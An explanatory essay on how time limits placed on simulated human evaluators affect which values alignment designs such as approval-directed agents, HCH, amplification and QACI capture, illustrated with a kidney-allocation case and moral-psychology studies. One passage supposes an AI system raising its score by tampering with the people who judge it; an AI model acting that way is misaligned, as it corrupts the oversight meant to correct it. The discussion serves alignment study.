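# Quick judgements and reflective values in simulated human evaluators

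## Simulated evaluators, time limits and two senses of "values"

A simulated evaluator is a model, emulation or hypothetical copy of a person whose verdicts an AI system uses to judge actions, answers or outcomes. Some proposals in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people value, give the evaluator only a small, fixed amount of time or information for each verdict. In these bounded formats, the time may range from a few seconds to, in some designs, a few hours. A quick answer may differ from the one the person would reach after thinking the matter through, so the limit affects which of their values guide the system.

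Simulated evaluators are proposed because real people cannot check everything a capable AI system does. No human supervisor could rate every step of a chess program's search for a move, for example. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, proposes predicting human ratings instead. An agent called Arthur estimates the rating that a human overseer called Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Hugh's deliberation is hypothetical, it can run longer than would be practical in reality, with help from assistants and powerful computers, and Arthur can apply the test to billions of small decisions a second. Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of slides on how machine learning might supply such predictions, describes the same kind of agent. Other designs,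 such as HCH (an idealised tree of copies of one person who answer questions with each other's help), construct the evaluator differently.

If giving a simulated evaluator more time takes no extra resources, a limit on that time needs some justification. Christiano's is that thinking for a very long time might change Hugh, who could come to care less about the real world or decide that he is living in a simulation. A few hours at a desk are closer to ordinary life, and a machine can predict their outcome more easily. For the real people whose answers train the predictor, cost is a separate reason to limit time. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) describe a video lecture whose errors come to light only after five hours of fact-checking. Collecting millions of judgements that each took that long would be too expensive.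 A system may therefore learn mostly from quick answers even where its designers wanted considered ones.

### One kidney, three answers

Suppose a hospital has one donated kidney and two patients who need it. One is 35, has three dependants and has waited a year. The other is 60, has no dependants and has waited seven years. Who should get the kidney?

The case resembles one in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation and built a personal dilemma for each. Their sample dilemma sets a patient with three dependants who has waited one year against a patient with no dependants who has waited seven. The case here adds the patients' ages, which almost all the interviewees raised without prompting, mostly because a younger patient has more life to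 gain.

Now let an AI system settle the matter by predicting what one particular woman, Ruth, would say.

With 20 seconds to answer, Ruth picks the younger patient because three children might lose a parent and she has no time to take in much else. This is a realistic pace for research on moral preferences. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) gave each participant 60 kidney comparisons in sessions that averaged about 22 minutes, or a little over 20 seconds per comparison.

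Given an hour, Ruth reads about dialysis, which filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, and learns that patients on it live five to ten years on average. Seven years of waiting now seems to her like most of the time the older patient can expect to have, so she changes her answer. Four of the 20 interviewees used the same figure similarly, treating waiting time as important only once it fell between five and ten years.

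With a simulated year, she can study transplant medicine, spend time with patients and argue with people who would lose out under each possible rule. Suppose she goes back to choosing the younger patient, now because she has concluded that a scarce organ should go where it adds the most years of life, not because of the children. She has also concluded that hospitals should deal with long waits by finding more donors.

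Ruth's first two answers are quick judgements, meaning verdicts that a person gives within a time limit of seconds to about an hour. Her answer after the year is a slow judgement, the same person's verdict on the same question after much longer thought, research or discussion. Researchers draw the line between quick and slow in different places, so the terms mean little without a stated duration. Evans and colleagues call a judgement fast if it takes roughly 30 seconds or less. Their participants had only minutes to make slow judgements, so most of those would count as quick on the scale used for Ruth.

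The two senses of "values" correspond roughly to the two ends of that scale. Ruth's intuitive values are the leanings that show in her immediate verdicts, here a strong pull towards protecting children. Her reflective values are what she would endorse after considering the relevant facts, the arguments and her other commitments. A slow judgement is evidence of reflective values, but it could also result from value drift, a change in a person's values during deliberation that the person, as they were at the start, would not accept as an improvement. Suppose Ruth spends the year alone with the problem, comes to believe that both patients exist only inside a computer, and answers that it does not matter who gets the kidney. At the start, she would probably accept the argument about years of life if someone took her through it, but she would not accept the conclusion that neither patient matters.

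A weakness of this test is that Ruth has not heard the arguments at the start, so her refusal might reflect either her values or her ignorance. The definition does not specify how much she may learn before her refusal counts.

A changed answer may also involve no change of values. Keswani and colleagues distinguish "legitimate" changes in moral preference from the effects of tiredness, wandering attention and other morally arbitrary causes, but found the two hard to tell apart from choices alone. Some of their participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Fatigue could explain this, but so could participants gradually working out what mattered to them. Repeating a question does at least expose the inconsistency. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) used this method, presenting people with the same kidney choices on ten occasions over two weeks and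 varying the order of the patients' features.

The last term, fidelity, is how closely the verdicts a system uses match the person's reflective values. If the good version of Ruth's year reveals those values, her 20-second answer matches them and her one-hour answer does not, so extra time made her verdict worse before it made it better. The 20-second match is partly luck. If the older patient had the three dependants, a system that had learned Ruth's quick rule might choose that patient, against her considered view. A single match therefore shows little, and fidelity is a property of many verdicts taken together.

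### The clock and the kind of thinking

*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviewed the evidence on logical, moral and cooperative choices and found no solid ground for assuming that only deliberation can produce a particular type of answer. Intuition can apparently produce either type. This challenges a well-known version of dual-process theory. Dual-process theories contrast fast, effortless thinking ("system 1") with slower, effortful thinking ("system 2"), and this version assigns particular moral answers to each. It treats refusing to kill one person to save five as the intuitive response, and accepting the trade as the one that takes deliberation. If De Neys is right, we can't tell from Ruth's choice of patient whether she reasoned her way to it, and a time limit does not reliably filter out one kind of moral view.

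A fast verdict can rest on reasoning that someone did long ago. In De Neys's example, any educated adult knows in a split second whether a toddler should drink beer, and the speed doesn't make the answer less sound. A doctor with 20 years on transplant committees might settle Ruth's question in 20 seconds by drawing on hundreds of earlier cases. Fast thinking can be orderly even without that experience. One of the kidney interviewees decided quickly between two patients by setting aside working hours and waiting time, then noting that dependants, years of life gained and weight all favoured the same person. For such reasons, Evans and colleagues define fast and slow judgements by the time they take and whether they draw on outside information. They don't specify the mental process, so a fast judgement may include some quick analysis.

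The opposite mismatch is more troubling for anyone who wants to give the evaluator more time. Ruth might choose the younger patient at once because she is a mother herself, then spend the whole hour collecting arguments for that choice. Her answer would be slow and well defended, but it would still express her first reaction. There is weak evidence that people's accounts of how they choose can be inaccurate. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, participants with the steadiest answers seemed to decide on very few features of the patients, but tended to name more features as important when asked afterwards. This may be imperfect memory of how they decided, and it falls short of rationalisation.

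The interviews offer some evidence on the other side. While explaining their views, four of the 20 people changed their minds about whether some feature mattered. For two of them the feature was dependants, which decides Ruth's first answer. Keswani and colleagues suggest that talking it through brought up other reasons these people also cared about. But an interviewer was asking them for reasons, and an evaluator working alone under a time limit might not look for any.

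People also do not always use all the time they are allowed. Participants in the experiment by Evans and colleagues could stop early, so some of the "slow" answers may have taken 30 seconds or less. When people do take longer, it can be because they find the question difficult. In the larger kidney study, longer response times went with slightly less stable answers, even after the analysis adjusted for how hard each comparison was for the participant. A designer who sets a one-hour limit therefore caps the evaluator's thinking time without determining how the evaluator will use it.

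### How long the thought, how distant the aim

How long someone deliberates is also independent of how far into the future the resulting preference applies. Ruth can think for a year about her question, which concerns one organ this week, or say in 20 seconds what sort of transplant system she wants her grandchildren to have.

Writers on alignment have often confused these two scales, partly because "short" can describe either. The confusion comes up in forum discussions of iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), Christiano's scheme for building a capable AI system out of the judgements of a person with AI helpers. Preferences-as-elicited are what a person says or chooses under the actual conditions of the question. Short-term preferences-on-reflection are what the person would want to happen in the near term if they had a long time to think about it. A comment under the forum post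 *List of resolved confusions about IDA* explains the second term using AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win the game. Its short-term preference is the next move ranked highest by its policy network, which proposes moves without searching ahead. Its short-term preference-on-reflection is the next move it would choose after an enormous search through possible continuations. Both short-term preferences are about the next move and differ only in how much thinking goes into them.

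The discussion also gives the idea a mathematical form. For a reasonable program, reflection on a move *m* approaches the quantity

P(win | *m*),

the true probability of winning the game after playing *m*. The network's first impression is a rough estimate of that number and a longer search gives a better one, so there are intermediate degrees of reflection between the glance and the ideal. Evans draws a related parallel with the Go program AlphaGo. A neural network can learn to imitate the moves of human experts, and it can also learn to imitate the results of a tree search. In the latter case a fast response carries the product of slow work, much as the experienced doctor's does.

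Chess is a simpler case than ethics because searching longer doesn't change what counts as a win. Ruth's deliberation can change her view of what she is trying to achieve, as it did when she moved from protecting children to adding years of life, and there is no fixed probability to check her final answer against. The analogy explains the vocabulary well, but it doesn't show that thinking longer brings a person closer to a right answer.

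A short-term preference is about near-term events, but the person ranks those events by all their consequences, including remote ones. Ruth can care about this week's operation because of what it means for three children over the next 30 years. The distinction was drawn in reply to a participant in these discussions who misread "short-term" and worried that an AI system devoted to such preferences would keep giving people sweets, since people like the taste and hold back only to protect their later health.

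Some wishes hardly make sense as elicited preferences. A person may want to stay in control of an AI system but be unable to tell whether they are, so an answer on the spot is weak evidence of whether they have what they want. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a preference is a poor stand-in for those reasons and values. On this view, Ruth's choice at 20 seconds is what she could put together in that time from the reasons that came to mind. It may not even reveal a settled intuition, since different wording or a different order of facts could have brought other reasons to mind.

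A time-limited format collects the preferences a simulated person expresses when asked (preferences-as-elicited), and its designers hope these can stand in for the preferences the person would hold after longer thought (preferences-on-reflection). Stopping Ruth after an hour prevents her from deciding, over a year of thought, that the patients do not matter, but it also prevents her from finding a better reason for her choice. It is unclear whether a short limit preserves a person's values or only their first reactions.

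## Designs that give the evaluator minutes or hours

Christiano's first design gave the simulated person practically unlimited time. His later designs, and one by other researchers, limited each judgement to a few days, one day or 15 minutes. Nearly all of them still aim for the answer the person would give after long reflection.

### A hypothetical person with centuries to think

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to write down a goal for a powerful AI system without first settling what is good. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for this approach, in which designers specify a process for finding the right values instead of specifying the values themselves. Christiano's process starts with a mathematical model of one person, the simplest one that fits records of how that person responded to what they saw and heard. It places the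 modelled person in an imaginary environment with an enormously powerful computer and as long as they need to reflect. The modelled person then returns a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score, and the AI system's goal is to make that score as high as possible.

Nobody would run the simulation, so the AI system would have to estimate what the person would conclude and act on the estimate. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay on the proposal, compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to define but hard to compute exactly. Christiano thought the design was the first precise statement of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI system pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

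The target here is an extreme form of reflective values, and the person's quick verdicts play no part. The 2023 essay objects that the designers' own value judgements still affect the result, through choices that look technical. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, so a designer might leave hunger out of the model. But the capacity to suffer from hunger may be part of what makes people care about each other. Over centuries of reflection, small choices like this could change the conclusion, and so could the choice of when to stop. Christiano would let the person continue until their views have settled. The essay accepts that they might settle, but whether they do could also depend on how the designers set up the environment.

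Christiano later gave two reasons for moving on. First, an AI system might be capable enough to gain power but still reason badly about such an abstract definition. Second, the people in the definition would live in circumstances very unlike real life, and might reach conclusions that real people would not.

### Real people, with a check every hour

In the later version, the deliberation happens in the real world. The AI system keeps people safe, lets them think however they like, and preserves as many options as it can until they know what they want. After a very long time, they review all of the system's inputs and outputs and score its behaviour from −1 to 1, where 0 means nothing morally relevant happened. That score is the system's utility. The system has to act long before it learns the score, but even if it is very unsure what people will eventually value, keeping them safe and then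 doing what they ask is a good way to get a high score.

Moving the judges into the real world creates a new problem, because the AI system could raise its score by tampering with them. Christiano's proposed remedy adds a second, much shorter judgement. Over each short period, such as an hour, the person looks at who they have become and estimates what fraction of their value the change has destroyed. For simplicity, Christiano then ignores negative outcomes and puts the final score on a scale from 0 to 1. The utility is the product of the final score *F* and the fraction of value that survived each hour:

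*U* = *F* × (1 − *l*₁) × (1 − *l*₂) × … × (1 − *l*ₙ)

where *l*₁ is the loss in the first hour, and so on. If the system killed the person and put an obedient robot in their place, one factor would fall to zero and no later score could make up for it. If the hourly scores were simply added together, enough good hours could outweigh the murder.

Small, steady losses also compound under the formula. Ten years contain about 87,600 hours, so a loss of one part in 100,000 every hour would leave only about 42% of the value. Christiano expected most of the hourly losses to be exceptionally small, and acknowledged many problems with combining the numbers this way.

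The hourly check uses a quick judgement for its own sake, relying on modest preferences such as not getting hurt, feeling safe and getting a hamburger when one asks for it. These preferences don't cover whether the person will still be safe five hours later. The person only has to notice that something has interfered with their thinking, which is close to the test for value drift, and doesn't have to know what a good future would be. But they can notice interference only if they understand their surroundings as well as the AI system does, and tampering too subtle for them would look like no loss. Christiano regarded giving people that level of understanding as the core of the safety problem.

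A still later version returns to prediction: the AI system considers futures it could bring about and predicts what the people living in them would want. Ideally, these people would have no reason to suspect that their role was to define an AI system's goal. This avoids some of the strangeness of the 2012 design, in which the modelled person knows they are in an artificial situation and may reason differently because of it.

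### Judging actions instead of worlds

Asking the evaluator a smaller question makes a shorter deliberation more plausible. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano compares *U*(*w*), how good a person would judge a possible world *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection, with *U*′(*a*), how good they would judge an action *a* to be after the same process. He argues that an AI system could aim at a high expected value of *U*′ as easily as of *U*.

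Possible worlds are vast and complicated, and to evaluate them people might have to "become very different people than we are today". Actions are closer to ordinary experience. The evaluator still has to understand what an action would lead to, but only as well as the AI system does, since a consequence the system can't anticipate couldn't affect its choice. A definition based on evaluating actions doesn't set a time limit, but it reduces the reflection a good answer requires, which makes hours or days look less inadequate.

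Christiano calls systems that serve their users' short-term preferences about what to do next act-based agents. Some predict which actions the user would approve of, some imitate what the user would do, and some try to infer what the user wants in the near future. Arthur, who acts on Hugh's predicted ratings, is an example of the first kind. Christiano suggested giving the hypothetical Hugh a few hours for each rating. In Evans's example, the evaluator has five days to consider progress on the task, safety limits and longer-term effects.

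In either case, the stated target is Hugh's considered rating. A rating he gave in 30 seconds would matter only as evidence of it.

Act-based agents are attractive mainly because they tolerate errors. Even a crude model of Hugh would predict that he doesn't want Arthur to kill him, and that he would rather Arthur asked him what to do than manipulated him. An agent that starts with a slightly wrong model of Hugh will therefore tend to ask him, and Hugh can correct it. An agent that maximises a slightly wrong utility function over whole worlds may never let him correct it.

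An act-based agent has only as much foresight as the person whose verdicts it predicts. If Hugh wouldn't see what is wrong with an action after considering it for a few hours, Arthur has no reason to avoid it. Christiano hoped that people's abilities would grow along with those of AI systems as the two worked closely together. He also expected the design to be replaced by the time society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than when he wrote.

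It is also hard to separate a preference about an action from broader goals. A chess player may like the look of castling and want to keep a bishop, win the game, earn respect for their research team and have a fulfilling life. All of these can affect how they rate the next move. Christiano concedes that it isn't clear which of these levels a system should learn from, or at which levels mistakes are harmless.

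### A person who can consult copies of themselves

In Christiano's essay *Implementing our considered judgment*, a forerunner of HCH, the evaluator receives each question *Q* as a computer file and has a few days to write an answer in another file. During that time they can run experiments, write programs, talk to friends and consult an oracle, *J*, which instantly gives their own considered judgement on any other question. That judgement is whatever they would have written if they had spent the same few days on the other question, with access to the same oracle.

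This sounds circular, but it has a precise form. Let *R*ᴶ be the person's answers when they can consult *J*. Then *J* represents their considered judgement if

*J* = *R*ᴶ

so that spending another few days with the oracle would change none of its answers. Christiano describes this as a reflective equilibrium. Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which guarantees that certain functions send at least one point to itself, shows that such a *J* always exists, provided that it can answer partly at random.

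The theorem doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium. If a text *V* led anyone who read it to answer their own question with *V*, an oracle that always returned *V* would satisfy the equation perfectly. *V* would be an extreme case of a corrupting input, a text or argument that changes an evaluator's values or aims for the worse within the time allowed. Christiano thinks that such an extreme outcome is unlikely and that people could guard against milder ones by examining their own reasoning in great detail.

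With a good oracle, a person can solve problems far beyond their own ability. For example, someone who isn't good at chess can find out whether white can force a win in a position. They consider each of white's moves and ask the oracle whether white wins from the resulting position. The oracle's answer comes from a copy of the person who did the same thing one move later, and so on down to positions that are already checkmate.

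The time limit matters because each copy has to use the oracle sensibly. Christiano thinks a four-year-old with this oracle would still play terribly, and that an adult with only a few seconds per question wouldn't give reasonable answers either. An adult knows to ask "How should I approach this question?" and, given a few days, has time to act on the reply. So the limit has to be long enough for someone to organise the work well, but it needn't be long enough to do all of it.

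No such oracle exists, so the essay replaces it with a prediction program. In 99% of cases the program predicts what the person would answer. In the other 1% the person answers, and the program adds the result to the records it learns from. If the practice questions were random files, nearly all of them would be gibberish, and the program could be right about 99.999% of them but wrong about every question that makes sense. Christiano therefore draws the practice questions from the kind that the machine has to answer in use.

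HCH, which Christiano described in 2016, keeps the recursion but arranges it as a tree of people. A person called Hugh receives a question and can pass smaller questions to copies of himself, who can do the same. Each copy sees the question it received and the replies to any questions it asked, and returns an answer to the copy above. The top Hugh's answer is the output.

The definition leaves open how long each Hugh gets. One version that Christiano discussed with a reader gives each copy a day and ten questions, with ten levels in all. That makes about 1.1 billion copies, which together do roughly three million years of work. Christiano guessed that such a tree could roughly get from knowing no calculus to general relativity. The reader was less sure, because one day isn't enough for a person to become fluent in calculus.

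Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely. HCH therefore aims at reflective judgment, and each copy's short contribution is only part of the calculation. People disagree about whether the parts add up to what one person would conclude after thinking for a very long time, because the tree is organised more like a bureaucracy than a single long life.

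Iterated distillation and amplification is a way of approaching HCH with machine learning. It starts with a person, *H*, and a weak AI assistant, *A*₀. In the amplification step, *H* tackles tasks with the help of many copies of *A*₀. In the distillation step, engineers train a faster system, *A*₁, to do what that whole team does. Then *H* works with copies of *A*₁, and the cycle repeats:

*A*ₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(*H*, *A*ₙ))

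On one reading of Christiano's posts, *H* has between 15 minutes and a day for each input, and some versions also limit how much *H* may read. *H* doesn't have to be an expert, but must try to be helpful and be able to divide a task into manageable pieces. A textbook maths problem is a useful test, because it isn't obvious that people who had never studied the subject could solve one together if each had only 15 minutes with the book.

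### One day, replayed with new questions

The question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) is a proposal from Orthogonal, an AI alignment research group. It begins with a real exchange in which a program creates a large file of random data, one gigabyte in one account of the plan, and sends it to a user's computer. The user opens the file, thinks for a day and sends back a file of their own. The program does nothing else until the user's reply arrives.

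The random file's contents matter only as a marker. A random file of that size almost certainly appears nowhere else, so an AI system can use it to pick out this one day from the history of the world. The system's goal then depends on what the user would have sent back if the file had contained something else, such as a request for a good way to score actions.

Leake and Persson put this into mathematical form. In their version, the AI system reads the user's hypothetical answer as a piece of mathematics, which has to produce a scoring function over a finite set of possible actions. The system can't be certain which part of which possible universe contains the user, so it considers many hypotheses and gives more weight to simpler ones. If *s*ₕ is the scoring function that the user would return under hypothesis *h*, and *w*ₕ is the weight of that hypothesis, the total score of an action *a*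 is, in the simplest version,

*S*(*a*) = Σₕ *w*ₕ *s*ₕ(*a*)

and the system looks for an action whose total is high. Leake and Persson also mention replacing this average with a bargaining method, to make it harder for one scoring function to threaten another. They considered having the user score whole worlds but saw no advantage in it, so the design ends up close to the one in *Indirect decision theory*.

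A day is too short to work out what an AI system should value, so instead of a final answer, the user can return an expression that refers to another replay of the same day, with a file containing their progress so far. The next copy continues from there, and the chain can go on for any number of days until a copy marks an answer as final.

The replayed day took place before the AI system began to act, so the system can't influence the person it is predicting. The plan also needs only one real day of a person's work, while amplification needs a person in every round. However, a chain of millions of days gives accidents many chances to happen. A truck might hit a simulated user during a walk, or the user might drop a coffee cup on the keyboard and send garbled text that the system would interpret as mathematics. The suggested fix is to put slightly different versions of each question to a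 thousand copies and throw out garbled answers. This wouldn't do much about a persuasive bad idea that spread from copy to copy. The only response to that worry was that such a spread seemed unlikely enough for the plan to remain promising.

QACI's stated target is again reflective values, and the one-day answer was never meant to be an adequate statement of them. An index of posts about the plan, *the qaci alignment plan table of contents*, has a heading that describes QACI as an implementation of "long reflection / CEV". The long reflection is an extended period in which people would work out what they value before making irreversible choices. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI system should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.

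| Design | Who judges, and for how long | What they return | Role of the quick verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 formalisation | A modelled person, for centuries or longer | A utility function | None |
| Later version | Real people, for a very long time | A score from −1 to 1, and hourly estimates of loss | Detects tampering |
| Act-based agents | A modelled overseer, for hours or days | A rating of one action | Evidence of the considered rating |
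| HCH and amplification | A person with copies or AI assistants, for 15 minutes to a few days each | An answer to one question | One part of a larger calculation |
| QACI | Copies of one user, for a day each | A mathematical expression | One step in a chain |

### How value questions get into factual tasks

A 15-minute limit seems harmless if the questions are factual. A copy of Ruth, the woman who judged the kidney case, could easily count the patients in a hospital's records who had waited more than five years, and deliberating longer wouldn't change the number. But many tasks that look factual also require the evaluator to judge what matters.

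Suppose a hospital asks an amplified version of Ruth to summarise the important points of an 80-page report on kidney allocation. The Ruth at the top gives each copy one chapter and 15 minutes to pick its three most important points. The copy with the chapter on waiting times finds four: the average wait, a breakdown by region, a comparison of patients with and without dependants, and a note that older patents often die before their turn comes. Which one it should drop depends on what the reader should care about, and the copy can't work that out from the chapter alone. With so little time, it will probably go by its first impression, so Ruth's quick concern for children may lead it to keep the comparison of dependants and drop the deaths of older patients. The Ruth at the top sees only the three points it chose, so she may never learn about the fourth, however carefully she thinks.

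Answering "Is this plan reasonable?" requires a value judgement. Suppose the hospital plans to shorten waits by accepting kidneys from older donors. Some copies of Ruth can estimate how many extra transplants this would allow, and others can estimate how many of those kidneys would fail early. A copy still has to decide whether the extra transplants are worth the extra failures, and whether the patients who have waited longest should be the ones to take the risk. Ruth is therefore weighing some patients' interests against others', although the word "reasonable" makes the question sound like a check on the hospital's competence.

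*Implementing our considered judgment* recommends extra checking to protect against mistakes. Before each step, the person can ask whether it might introduce an error and how to reduce the risk. This should work well for the estimates of kidney failure. It helps less with the trade, because a copy needs some standard for judging the answer to be an error, and under the same time limit it will probably use the same intuitive values that produced the answer.

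The most serious example comes from discussions of how an overseer should divide up a request. The overseer has to find out what action the user wants, and an obvious way to divide this task is to ask one copy "What are the user's values?" and another "What action is best according to these values?" The first question then looks like research and the second like planning.

If Ruth is the user, the first copy might study her choices for 15 minutes and report that she wants to protect children, which is a fair description of her intuitive values. The second copy takes the description as given and looks for the action that serves it best, which might be a rule that parents always come first, whatever their chances of surviving the operation. Ruth wouldn't want this, even on her first reaction. She favoured one parent over one other patient and knew that other things mattered too. The first copy's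 description was accurate enough to predict that choice but is too rough to optimise.

Researchers describe this division of the task as not corrigible, meaning that it doesn't leave the user able to notice and correct the system's mistakes. One copy has to describe Ruth and the other has to plan for her, so neither has a reason to suggest asking her. An overseer who thought more like an act-based agent might ask, "Would she want us to check with her first?" This is also a question about values, but a rough answer does less damage.

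QACI makes this more explicit, because its first question can ask for a good way to score actions. The copies can spend as many days on it as they want, but one copy eventually has to decide, in a single day and with whatever its predecessors passed on, that the answer is good enough to mark as final. A designer could try to give value questions more time than factual ones, in QACI or in HCH, but someone would first have to recognise the value questions. In the hospital summary, that would be the Ruth who had 15 minutes to divide up the report, and she thought she was asking for the main points of a chapter.

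## What extra time does to a moral or evaluative judgement

If the copy of Ruth who read the chapter on waiting times had worked for an hour instead of 15 minutes, she might have kept the point about older patients dying before their turn and dropped a different one. Whether that would bring the summary closer to her reflective values depends on how the extra time changed her judgement, and time can change a judgement in at least four ways.

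Extra time can reduce random variation in a judgement. When Ruth has 20 seconds to choose between the two kidney patients, the facts she notices depend partly on chance, and she might answer differently tomorrow. If she looks for longer, she notices most of the facts each time, so her answers vary less.

With more time, a person can also overcome an initial leaning. Ruth may favour the parent before she has considered anything, and she may need a minute to give proper weight to what she already knows about the other patient.

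In an hour, she can find new considerations, as she did when she read how long dialysis patients tend to live. She still judged by the same standard, but with a fact she had lacked.

Over the year, Ruth changed the standard itself, from protecting children to adding years of life.

Extra time can cause value drift only by changing the standard Ruth judges by, and a new standard isn't drift if she would have accepted it at the start. If time only makes her answer more consistent, reduces a bias or gives her a new fact, she still wants what she wanted before. Real deliberation mixes these effects. A month on a transplant ward would give her new facts and might also change what she cares about.

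### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model to explain both which of two answers a person gives and how long they take. Imagine a point that moves along a line as the person thinks. If it reaches +*a* they give one answer, and if it reaches −*a* they give the other. The point starts at *z*. It then drifts at an average speed *v* towards the answer that the evidence favours, while random noise of size *s* knocks it back and forth. The probability that it reaches +*a* first is

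*P*(upper) = [1 − exp(−2*v*(*z* + *a*)/*s*²)] / [1 − exp(−4*va*/*s*²)]

In a moral choice, "evidence" means the considerations the person weighs, and *v* is the balance between them. The starting point *z* is the person's initial leaning. The distance *a* is how much evidence the person wants before answering. People in a hurry answer with less evidence, so a short time limit acts like a small *a*.

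Let +*a* mean giving the kidney to the older patient, and suppose that Ruth's considerations moderately favour that answer, with illustrative values of *v* = 0.5 and *s* = 1. The table gives the chance that she chooses the older patient.

| Ruth's starting point | In a hurry (*a* = 0.6) | With more time (*a* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No leaning (*z* = 0) | 65% | 88% |
| Leaning towards the younger patient (*z* = −0.5) | 14% | 79% |

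If Ruth starts without a leaning, extra time only averages out noise in her judgement. She usually chooses the older patient with or without the extra time, but more reliably with it.

If Ruth starts at −0.5 and is in a hurry (*a* = 0.6), the point has to move only 0.1 to reach the younger patient's boundary, but 1.1 to reach the older patient's. Her chance of choosing the older patient is (1 − exp(−0.1)) / (1 − exp(−1.2)), or about 0.095 / 0.699, which is 14%. With *a* = 2, the considerations can overcome her initial leaning, and her typical verdict reverses even though she weighs the same things in the same way. The switch comes at about *a* = 1.09. In the model, she takes about 26 times as long on average with *a* = 2 as with *a* = 0.6.

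Which verdict better expresses Ruth's values depends on why she leans towards the younger patient. If she does so because she cares about children, the leaning is part of her intuitive values, and something is lost when it disappears with more time. If she does so because the younger patient's details came first on the page, the leaning is a mistake, and more time corrects it. Both causes would give the same *z*. A designer could tell them apart only by changing the question, for instance by putting the older patient first.

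New considerations and new standards change *v* itself. Think of *v* as a sum,

*v* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

where each *x* is a fact about the patients and each *w* is the weight Ruth gives it. The survival figure for dialysis added a term to the sum. Her decision to count years of life changed the weights. If either one took *v* from 0.5 to −0.5, the older patient's chances with *a* = 2 and no leaning would fall from 88% to 12%, and further thought on the same lines would only make the new answer firmer. From her verdict on this one case, nobody could tell whether she had learned something or had come to value something else. To find out, researchers would need her answers to many cases with different facts, enough to estimate the weights before and after.

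The model was built for simple choices that take seconds, and it doesn't fit every kind of choice. In *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?*, Hellmann and Pachur (2026) tested a version of it on choices between gambles. It captured the link between choices and response times in some settings, but its success depended heavily on the details of the task. They concluded that a better model would also need to account for how people acquire information. This is a serious gap when applying the model to Ruth's hour of reading, and a bigger one when applying it to her year.

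### Whether haste favours moral rules

The psychologist Joshua Greene developed the version of dual-process theory that links particular moral answers to fast and slow thinking. Most of the evidence for it comes from dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger into the trolley's path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger. Researchers call the answer that saves the most lives utilitarian, and the answer that respects a duty or a right deontological.

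Greene proposes that the thought of pushing someone sets off an immediate emotional alarm, and that people approve of pushing only when deliberation overrides it. Flipping a switch sets off a weaker alarm or none at all. If the theory is right, people in a hurry should give more deontological answers to dilemmas like the footbridge than people with extra time. A designer who set a short time limit would then be favouring the deontological side of an old dispute in ethics, probably without meaning to.

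Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2007), in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, tested the theory by distracting people. Each of 82 students read dilemmas that appeared on a screen one character at a time. In some trials, a stream of digits ran beneath the text and the student had to press a key at every 5 (described in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a recent critique of the theory). The distraction added about 0.75 seconds to utilitarian answers and had no effect on the speed of deontological ones, as the theory predicts, but it didn't make utilitarian answers less common. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* cites several experiments by other researchers in which people did give fewer utilitarian answers while remembering digits or patterns of dots.

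In *Time and moral judgment*, Suter and Hertwig (2011) gave ten moral dilemmas to 67 psychology students at the University of Basel. After reading each one, about half the students had at most eight seconds to say whether the proposed action was right, and the others had to wait three minutes before answering. In three of the dilemmas, someone uses physical force against an innocent person as a means of saving others. On these, the hurried students gave the deontological answer, that the action was wrong, 52% of the time, compared with 31% for those who waited, a medium-sized effect (*r* = 0.31). Time made no reliable difference on the other seven dilemmas.

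In a second experiment, Suter and Hertwig told 80 students either to answer quickly and intuitively or to take as long as they liked. The quick group gave 50% deontological answers and the unhurried group 32%, almost the same result as in the first experiment. But the unhurried group took only about 12 seconds on average, compared with about four and a half for the quick group. If deliberation caused the change, a few more seconds of it had about as much effect as the three minutes in the first experiment.

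Results from another 34 students cast some doubt on whether deliberation was the cause. These students spent three minutes on a distracting task and then gave their intuitive answers, which were also deontological 31% of the time. Suter and Hertwig suggest that people can keep thinking about a problem unconsciously. Alternatively, the first emotional reaction may fade, so a delay would change the verdict even if the person never thought about the dilemma again.

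A much larger experiment found no such pattern. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) gave four dilemmas to 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Some had to answer within 35 seconds, and others had to wait at least that long. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time and the delayed group 45.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

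Approval shifted in different directions across the dilemmas. On the footbridge, 25% of the hurried group approved of pushing the stranger, compared with 15% of those who had to wait, the reverse of what Greene's theory predicts. Approval in the switch dilemma was also higher under pressure, at 66% compared with 59% with a delay. In the lifeboat dilemma, where throwing an injured person overboard would save everyone else, 46% of the hurried group and 51% of the delayed group approved. That difference fits the theory, but the evidence for it is borderline.

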